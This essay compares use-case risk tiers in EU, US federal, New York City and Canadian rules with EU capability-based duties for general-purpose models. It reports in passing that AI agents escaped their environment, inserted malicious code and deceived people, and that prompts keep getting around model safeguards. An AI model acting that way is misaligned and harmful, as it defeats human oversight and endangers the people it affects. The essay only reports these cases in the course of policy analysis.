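# Can risk tiers based on use cases govern general-purpose AI models?

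## How use-case risk tiers work, and what general-purpose models change

Many rules regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by what people use it for. Lawmakers sort specific tasks or decisions, called use cases, into categories called risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties. Software that ranks job applicants usually falls into a heavily regulated tier because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, while a spam filter is in a light tier or none. The European Union (EU), the US federal government, New York City and Canada all have rules of this kind, though they cover very different organizations.

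Tiers are easiest to apply to software that does one job. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many jobs, and companies build the same model into search tools, coding assistants, customer service lines and office software. The developer cannot list a model's uses in advance, so it is unclear who should pick the tier, and when.

### The procedure

The schemes follow roughly the same steps. An organization lists the AI it uses or sells and classifies each entry by its purpose and possible effects on people. The tier then sets the duties, such as testing, documentation, human review and notice to the people affected. Most schemes allow exemptions or waivers. The organization then publishes some record of what it did, which a regulator or central office can check. In all four schemes, the regulated organization classifies its own AI, at least at first.

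The rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI outside national security systems include every step. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires each agency to list its AI use cases at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public copy. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement.

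Agency officials then decide which uses are high-impact. A use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human reviews the decision. The memo also names 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, parole decisions, federal hiring and government benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must say so in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer.

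For high-impact uses, agencies must at minimum test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment and have an uninvolved colleague review it, monitor results, train operators, keep humans accountable, and give affected people a way to get human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The exceptions are fairly broad. A Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement if the officer finds that it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions to remove a use from the tier. The current memo replaced the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*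 (2024), which had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", instead of one.

### The EU, New York City and Canada

The EU's AI Act reaches much further, to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. The second level is high-risk systems, and the third is systems that carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems have no duties under the tiers.

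Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws in Annex I. AI for robot-assisted surgery is the kind of example the Commission gives. Alternatively, the system may have one of the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. McCann FitzGerald's law firm note *Employment Spotlight* highlights four of them: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and essential services.

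The provider, the organization that puts the system on the market, decides which tier the system belongs in. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out a checklist for this. The provider asks whether the product is an AI system at all, what its intended purpose is (the use specified in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents), and whether Annex I or Annex III applies. If Annex III applies, the provider can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It then has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must submit.

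None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national enforcement bodies. Evidence from the EU's high-risk tier in 2026 can therefore show how organizations are preparing and classifying their systems, but not whether the duties work.

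New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower, with in effect one tier covering one kind of use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes the covered tools in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) as software that uses AI or statistical techniques to produce a prediction or classification, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. This includes screening as well as the final choice. An employer that uses such a tool needs an independent bias audit from within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how it scores them, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The employer posts a summary and gives candidates ten business days' notice.

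Employers initially decide whether their software fits the definition. The law has no inventory step and does not require vendors to audit. It also does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Canada uses a score instead of a yes-or-no question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and can cover systems that use no AI. It also covers pilots once their outputs affect real clients, which is stricter than the US federal rules.

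The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire filled in by the department that runs the system. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75. A project with 95 risk points scores about 56%, which puts it in Level III (51% to 75%) of four levels. If the department also earns at least 60 mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score, and the project drops to about 48%, or Level II. The level matters because, in the directive's April 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board itself. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, which looks odd for a risk assessment because it pulls the level down on the risk questions. Departments publish the results and have to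 redo the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

One legal distinction that matters for general-purpose AI is between a model and a system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the working product around it. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes models as essential components that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are models, and the ChatGPT app is a system. The US memo similarly treats the model as one component of an information system.

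Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, also defines a general-purpose system as one that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, such as an ordinary office chatbot. The line between model and system is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms from earlier generations of machine learning fit poorly when lawyers and engineers apply them to today's large language models. This matters because the EU gives model providers and system providers different obligations.

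The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. An office chatbot may involve three organizations: the developer of the model, the software company that builds the chatbot on it (which the Act calls a downstream provider), and the office whose staff use the chatbot. One company can hold the first two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

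The four schemes differ mainly in where classification starts. The EU starts with the provider's description of its product, while the US federal rules, New York's law and Canada's directive start with the organization that uses the tool. For software that does one job, the choice hardly matters, since seller and buyer both know what it is for. The seller of a chatbot knows how the product works but may have little idea what a particular office does with it. Rules that make the organization using the tool classify it therefore seem better suited to chatbots, provided that its managers know what their staff are doing.

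### One chatbot, three uses

For example, a public office that handles benefit claims might buy a chatbot built on a general-purpose model and tell staff to use it for drafting letters. A few months later, the personnel team, short of time, starts pasting in job applications and asking for summaries. Then caseworkers start pasting in benefit claims and asking whether to approve them. The software, contract and settings are all unchanged. Here is where each use would fall under each scheme if that scheme applied to the office.

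| What staff use the chatbot for | EU AI Act | US federal rules | New York City | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Transparency duties at most | Not high-impact | Outside the law | Outside the directive |
| Summarizing job applications | In a high-risk area, though an exemption may apply | High-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | Inside the law if the tool scores or sorts candidates and weighs heavily in the choice | Inside the directive |
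| Recommending benefit decisions | High-risk | High-impact if the recommendation is a principal basis for the decision | Outside the law | Inside the directive, at a level that depends on the score |

The top and bottom rows are fairly clear. Canada's guide excludes drafting documents but covers reviewing benefit claims and recommending approval or denial. It also covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system that assesses and prioritizes claims for unemployment or income support as high-risk. New York's law does not cover benefits because it applies only to employment.

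People will argue about the middle row. Annex III of the EU Act names systems intended to analyse and filter job applications, and a summary is plausibly a kind of analysis. But the provider might call it a preparatory task, which is one of the grounds for leaving the tier unless the system profiles people. A US agency would ask how far the hiring manager relied on the summary. In New York, a plain summary may not count as a prediction or classification, but one that ends with "strong candidate" probably does. Canada's rule is the simplest to apply, because it covers any summary that an officer sees while making the decision.

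The US memo's definition of an AI system complicates the case of the letters because it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, and gives a word processor as an example. If the office's chatbot is built into its word processor, it is not clear how that exclusion should apply once caseworkers start using the chatbot on claims.

All the schemes except New York's have some rule for a change of use. Canada's guide treats using a system to deliver a different service as a modification that brings even an older system into scope. The US memo counts a significant change of purpose as a significant modification, after which agencies must reassess. The EU's rule is stricter. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. On a literal reading, the benefits office could become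 the provider of a high-risk system because its caseworkers changed what they typed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns operators to work out in advance which changes will trigger new obligations. It adds that purpose and tier are harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The benefits office's change leaves no trace in procurement or IT records, so the rule applies in practice only if somebody notices the change.

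### Why the EU added rules for models

The EU's lawmakers ran into a version of this problem while writing the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. A company that supplied one model to thousands of other firms would have had few duties under that text, because a model on its own has no listed use. Most of the duties would have fallen on firms that could not see inside the model. The problem became much harder to ignore when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the law; its preamble dates the Parliament's position to 13 March 2024 and the Council's decision to 21 May 2024. The new chapter regulates models by what they can do, and under Recital 97 its rules continue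 to apply after a company builds the model into a product. The benefits office's chatbot therefore falls under two sets of rules. The model's developer has the same duties whatever the office does with the model, while the chatbot's tier still depends on whether staff use it to write letters or decide claims.

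## The case for regulating uses

Some researchers in law and computer science think that rules on models should be the exception, and that most duties should depend on how an organization uses the AI. In the benefits office, the harm to a claimant is a wrong refusal, and nobody can find one by examining the model alone.

### The same output in different places

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research point out that a wrong summary of a film review for personal use probably matters little, while a wrong summary of a legal contract may matter a lot, even if the same model produces both with the same error rate. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Similarly, invented facts are a serious fault in a tool that summarizes search results, but perhaps not in one that helps a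 novelist brainstorm. The team still wants someone to test the model itself. Its tendency to invent facts carries over into every product, so one test can inform many uses.

A better-known version of the argument concerns deliberate misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text looks like any other office email, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to. A developer could therefore only stop the model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mostly on defenses where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and blocklists of dangerous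 web addresses.

They admit some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other failures that do not involve misuse. The essay gives less support to risk tiers than its title might suggest, because New York's audits measure bias, and bias is one of the main reasons for regulating hiring software.

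The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes a model that writes one email and has no other information about the plan. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has much more evidence of the plan, and its developer could reasonably train it to stop. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, seems right to argue that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the workplace, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

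Even software with a single job can work well in one setting and poorly in another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

### Why a general-purpose model is a poor target

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed legal version of the argument. It begins with how developers build the two kinds of AI. A developer trains a credit-scoring tool on past loans with known outcomes, so everyone involved knows what the tool is for. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words in very large amounts of text, and can then do many tasks that nobody trained it for.

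Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all support decisions about people. They raise similar concerns about fairness, explanation and accountability, so one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such concern in common. Writing children's stories raises questions about age-appropriate content, legal drafting about invented facts and client confidentiality, and coding about security holes. A rule for the model has to leave out these details, and Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and regulators can learn little about any particular harm from these.

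Testing runs into the same difficulty. A tester can set aside some of the past loans and compare the credit-scoring tool's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. The test has a clear target, covers the kinds of cases the tool will be used for, and can be repeated by others. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so testers use sets of questions that measure broad abilities such as reasoning. The scores are a poor guide to how well the model would assess benefit claims, because its performance also depends on the instructions staff give it, any further training and how the office uses the answers.

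The paper applies this argument to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. The paper argues that such an assessment leaves out the users and organizations that shape what happens. This is convincing for hiring and benefits, but less convincing for the harms the bill was mainly about, such as help with biological weapons, because a tester can find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions without knowing who will buy it.

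Rules that define their target by technology also encourage workarounds. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits. Those crops fall outside the rules although they may be just as risky, or riskier. Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with rules based on training computation, which could cover a large climate model but not a small misinformation bot.

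They do accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules on uses must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. One candidate is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images is close to this, since it can cover a system whose provider failed to include adequate safeguards. They see biological weapons as another candidate, but also want regulators to look beyond AI to the physical steps an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for biological materials and licensing researchers.

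### Regulators who know the field, and people who can appeal

Another reason to regulate uses is that regulators already have relevant expertise. US regulators applied their own rules to automated tools in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. Banking regulators, for example, know how to recognize a bad lending decision. Copyright and weapons control also have their own legal tests, experts and tolerance for risk, and Wang and colleagues argue that a single AI framework would take decisions away from the people best placed to make them.

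Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue against relying on existing law. They compare US technology policy to software that has been patched too many times. In their view, Congress never properly regulated the markets for data, cloud computing, search and app stores that AI depends on, and the government now stretches laws written for other industries to cover AI. They want Congress to rebuild these rules and create a new expert agency. Their criticism of old laws does not rule out new rules on uses, but it shows a limit of the expertise argument. A regulator that knows housing may have no way to examine a model that hundreds of landlords rent from the same company.

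Some duties make sense only when an organization owes them to an identifiable person. A benefits claimant can use the appeal required by the US federal rules because there is a decision, a date and an office to write to. It is hard to say who would appeal against a model's release, or what they would ask for. New York's bias audit likewise works only if someone is selecting people. This is perhaps the best argument for rules on uses, although they don't address harms without an identifiable victim, such as a flood of disinformation.

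Companies that sell models stand to gain if the duties fall on their customers, and some of the support for this view comes from such companies. One of Wang's coauthors works at Microsoft Research, and Piorkowski's team is at IBM. However, Wang and colleagues think developers should keep some responsibility for what follows from their models. They note that the law rarely blames a telephone maker for crimes that people plan by phone, because the maker cannot foresee them, but that a small number of developers control the models on which everyone else builds. They also warn that deciding fault in court will be expensive, because a customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own data) mixes their work with the developer's.

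### Opposing rules on models without supporting tiers

Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject rules on models but do not turn to risk tiers. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues against measures such as restrictions on what AI companies can release. They prefer resilience, meaning that society gets better at withstanding misuse, and think ordinary policymaking can achieve it. They concede that the US federal government has been slow to invest in resilience.

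In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that do not rely on well-behaved models or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They also criticize people who protect existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. Strict rules on uses can protect institutions in the same harmful way, so the paper offers at best partial support for a long list of regulated uses.

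### Narrow lists and wide lists

People who do want lists disagree about how long they should be. The main argument for short lists is cost. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the idea to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought too much regulation was holding industry back. A regulator with limited staff can concentrate on the most dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. Australia's industry department made the same case in 2024, and gave parcel-sorting software as an example of AI that needs no extra safeguards. The argument is reasonable within limits, since inspectors who have to check parcel-sorting software have less time to check hiring tools.

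The EU has recently moved in this direction. The Omnibus took AI in machinery out of the Act's general high-risk rules and left it largely to machinery law. It also simplified paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover under €150 million.

Nine rights organizations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, opposed the package in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper coordinated by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi). They argue that company size is a poor proxy for risk, because a firm with a few hundred employees can sell surveillance tools. They doubt that machinery law, which deals with physical safety, will catch systems that monitor workers or treat them unfairly. They also object to letting providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk tier.

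The argument about length reflects a deeper one about whether people's rights should depend on a tier at all. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only if the decision relied on a high-risk system. If the provider of a hiring tool concludes that its product only does preparatory work for a human decision, and so is not high-risk, a rejected applicant loses that right without having had a say. Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should base its AI law on rights instead of risks. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights partly took this approach, setting out non-binding expectations of notice, explanation and protection from bias in any field.

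A mixture seems workable. The law could require notice and a route to a human reviewer for every significant decision about a person, since both are fairly cheap. Testing and documentation cost much more and are easier to justify for a limited list of uses.

### Deep uncertainty and gaming

Fry has a more basic objection to risk tiers. People usually define risk as the probability of an outcome multiplied by its impact, which works for a machine whose parts fail at known rates. Fry draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black, who separates risks, which people can estimate, from uncertainties, which they cannot. With new AI systems, people may not know which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are.

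Fry also argues that the word "risk" makes value judgments look like calculations. Even in food safety, an older field with plenty of data, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored risks differently under the same EU rules. The people who set the tiers may also overlook harms they do not experience. Fry cites an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women. Fry considers this a serious harm that the EU's tiers fail to recognize.

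The uncertainty objection applies more strongly to Canada's questionnaire than to the EU's list, because a points score is a kind of calculation. The EU's high-risk list is mostly a set of political choices about which decisions matter most in people's lives. Lawmakers can decide that employers should test hiring software without knowing how often it discriminates. But the list does not cover uses that nobody has thought of. For those, Fry suggests more responsive regulation, in which regulators watch how companies behave, combine several tools and adjust their approach as they learn. Fry leaves the details to future research.

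Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies will adapt to regulators' classifications. They may split a product into parts, rename it or shift a function to a less regulated business, which improves compliance on paper but moves the harm elsewhere. The argument is theoretical, but some of the incentives are easy to see. EDRi notes that a high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 may avoid the full duties unless someone modifies it substantially, which rewards companies for launching early.

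Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about technical rules, so gaming does not clearly favor either side. How easily a rule can be gamed depends on how hard the regulated feature is to change. A seed company could switch techniques and still sell much the same crop. An employer with 4,000 applications for one job cannot easily give up sorting them, so the use is a fairly stable target. But the employer can easily call the sorting a "summary", so rules on uses need someone to check what the software does in the office.

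### How quickly the EU can change its list

One objection to lists is that nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Supporters reply that lawmakers can amend the list. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the high-risk list and the list of bans need changes.

The Commission can then change the high-risk list without a new law. Article 7 lets it adopt a delegated act, a measure that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (six, if either asks for an extension). With drafting and consultation, a change might take about a year after officials notice a problem.

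But the Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, such as employment or essential services, and only if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding an area requires ordinary legislation, and the first review of whether to do so is not due until August 2028. So the Commission could add a new kind of workplace monitoring fairly quickly, but probably not companion chatbots.

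The Commission does not appear to have added anything to the high-risk list in this way by December 2026, which is not very surprising because the duties attached to the list have not yet started. Lawmakers did add abusive sexual images to the list of bans, but through the Omnibus. The Commission proposed that package in November 2025, the Parliament and Council agreed on its final text on 7 May 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. EDRi complains that this bypassed the annual review and proper consultation with the people affected. The review would have ended in a legislative proposal anyway, because the delegated power does not cover bans. Ordinary lawmaking took only about a year, roughly as long as the supposedly faster route might take, though few harms get as much political attention as this one did.

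A legislature can also avoid the problem if it defines the regulated uses by their effects, as the US federal rules and Canada's directive largely do. Neither government had to foresee that caseworkers would paste benefit claims into a chatbot. But broad definitions leave more to the judgment of the official who classifies the use.

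## The case for regulating models by what they can do

Rules based on a list of uses apply only once someone puts a model to one of those uses, which is too late for some dangers. A model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious has that ability as soon as it is trained, and an attacker who wants the explanation will not belong to a regulated sector. Supporters of regulating models themselves therefore want someone to check them for such abilities before release.

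They make a similar argument about ordinary flaws, which can carry over into every product, as the IBM team noted about invented facts. If a model rates job applications lower when the applicant has a foreign name, each company selling a recruitment product built on it would have to find the fault separately. The developer could find it once, and is usually the only party with the training data and equipment to correct the model itself. A customer can add filters or switch to another model, but cannot fix the original for everyone else.

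### How the argument developed

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) applied this reasoning to the EU's draft law in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*. Customers choose what to use a chatbot for, so on one reading of the draft, the high-risk duties would start only when a customer used it in a high-risk area. By then, any bias or privacy violation in the training data would already have reached many products. The draft also let a provider avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. On the opposite reading, every system with a possible high-risk use would count as high-risk, which would burden nearly all of them.

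They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties, including fair treatment of the people whose work developers use for training. They also wanted developers of very large models to check regularly for harm to rights and society, as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of the largest online platforms. The chapter that lawmakers added to the final AI Act came fairly close to this, with duties on copyright and training data and a category for systemic risk.

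Helberger and Diakopoulos worried mostly about bias, privacy, mistakes and disinformation. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worried more about disasters. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable foundation models that could seriously threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

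They argued that rules for particular sectors would miss some of these harms. Abilities can appear without warning, even after release, and nobody can test a model on every task it might do. Users discovered, for example, that models solve many more problems when told to think step by step. Safeguards also fail, because people keep finding prompts that get around them. Models can also spread to criminals, who are not covered by rules for hospitals and banks. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model on application, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites.

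The group wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and possibly licences. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before release and let outside experts examine them. The group conceded that the harm in an output may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue about phishing, and it wanted frontier rules alongside sector rules.

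People in industry and government now make similar arguments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and said the industry should slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that the EU had already written much of this into law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she cited cases from the summer in which agents escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. These cases support regulating models by capability, since an agent can escape while doing a task that no tier covers. Large developers have an interest in supporting such rules, though, because they can afford to comply more easily than newcomers can.

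### What the EU requires of model providers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not say how to measure generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it was trained with fewer than 10²³.

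Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and share it with companies that build on the model and, on request, with regulators. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models can skip the documentation. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until August 2027.

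The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. This is a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. Providers can know this before training starts, because they plan their computing budgets in advance.

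A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk and still counts the model as risky. This is much stricter than the EU's use tiers, where providers can exempt their own products.

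The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Only one of these criteria concerns computation, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The same paper argues that a model must have powerful abilities and also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

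Once a model is in this category, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which must contain measurable risk tiers (levels of danger from a model, not categories of use), thresholds for unacceptable risk and numerical indicators, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The Code's safety chapter centers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) note in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*.

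The Code also makes providers name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one commitment divides this responsibility into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people assigned to these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

*Global AI Governance Overview* argues that the Code gives too little guidance on turning these requirements into risk management that works. The Commission's 2026 report partly addresses this with priorities and a checklist, but only for the commitment on responsibilities. Technical standards do not provide this guidance either. According to the European Parliament's research note, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026 and was pointing companies to the Code instead.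 A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, a benefit the Code cannot provide. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking the model rules (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Model rules underneath use tiers

The EU kept its use-based tiers and added rules for the underlying models. If the benefits office's chatbot runs on one of the most advanced models and caseworkers use it to decide claims, three sets of duties apply at once.

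| Layer | What brings the duties into play | Who has them | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Broad abilities, usually with more than 10²³ training operations | Model developer | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, other evidence of the most advanced abilities, or designation | Model developer | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
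| High-risk system | Use on benefit claims | Chatbot company, or the office if it changed the intended purpose | The high-risk duties, from December 2027 |

The upper layer depends on the lower ones. The chatbot company cannot properly document a system for assessing claims without some information about the model inside it, which the developer's documentation is supposed to provide. If the developer breaks the rules, the chatbot company can complain to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising models.

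The design handles ordinary flaws less well than the argument for it might suggest. A developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold must describe the model, but the model rules do not require it to test for bias or correct any it finds. Above the threshold, the developer must reduce systemic risks. These could include a model marking down job applicants with foreign names, since the definition covers effects on fundamental rights that spread at scale. But the Code focuses mainly on weapons, so whoever tests the recruitment product may well have to find the fault.

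Companies that adapt a model rarely take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and even then they only have to document the modification. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁵, which few could afford. Fine-tuning can improve a model at a particular task with far less computation, and Anderljung and colleagues listed it as one way for dangerous abilities to appear after release.

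### Estimating the computation

Providers can estimate training computation from the hardware they used, or from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

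One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training it takes an estimated 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion operations, or about 3.7 × 10²³. That is above the threshold for general-purpose models, but the model would need about 27 times as much computation to reach 10²⁵. A model trained on the same data would need about 46 billion parameters to reach that level.

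The amount of training data matters as much as the size of the model. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations and puts it below the general-purpose threshold. A model with just 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

These figures are fairly rough. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ might have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. Regulators also rely on developers to report the figures accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical way to check them.

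### Where computation misleads

The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The EU's guidelines exclude weather models that cannot generate language or images, however much computation went into training them, so they do not cover the large climate model that Wang and colleagues worried about. The EU could still miss their other example, a small misinformation bot.

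The threshold also stays fixed while the computation behind the most advanced models grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that this computation has doubled about every six months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in three years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

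The Act defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve, but the numerical threshold does not change with them. A developer whose model is above the threshold but well behind the most advanced models can try to rebut the presumption, but must do so separately for each model. The Commission could change the threshold with a delegated act. It could also clarify how it will designate models below the threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given this work a lower priority.

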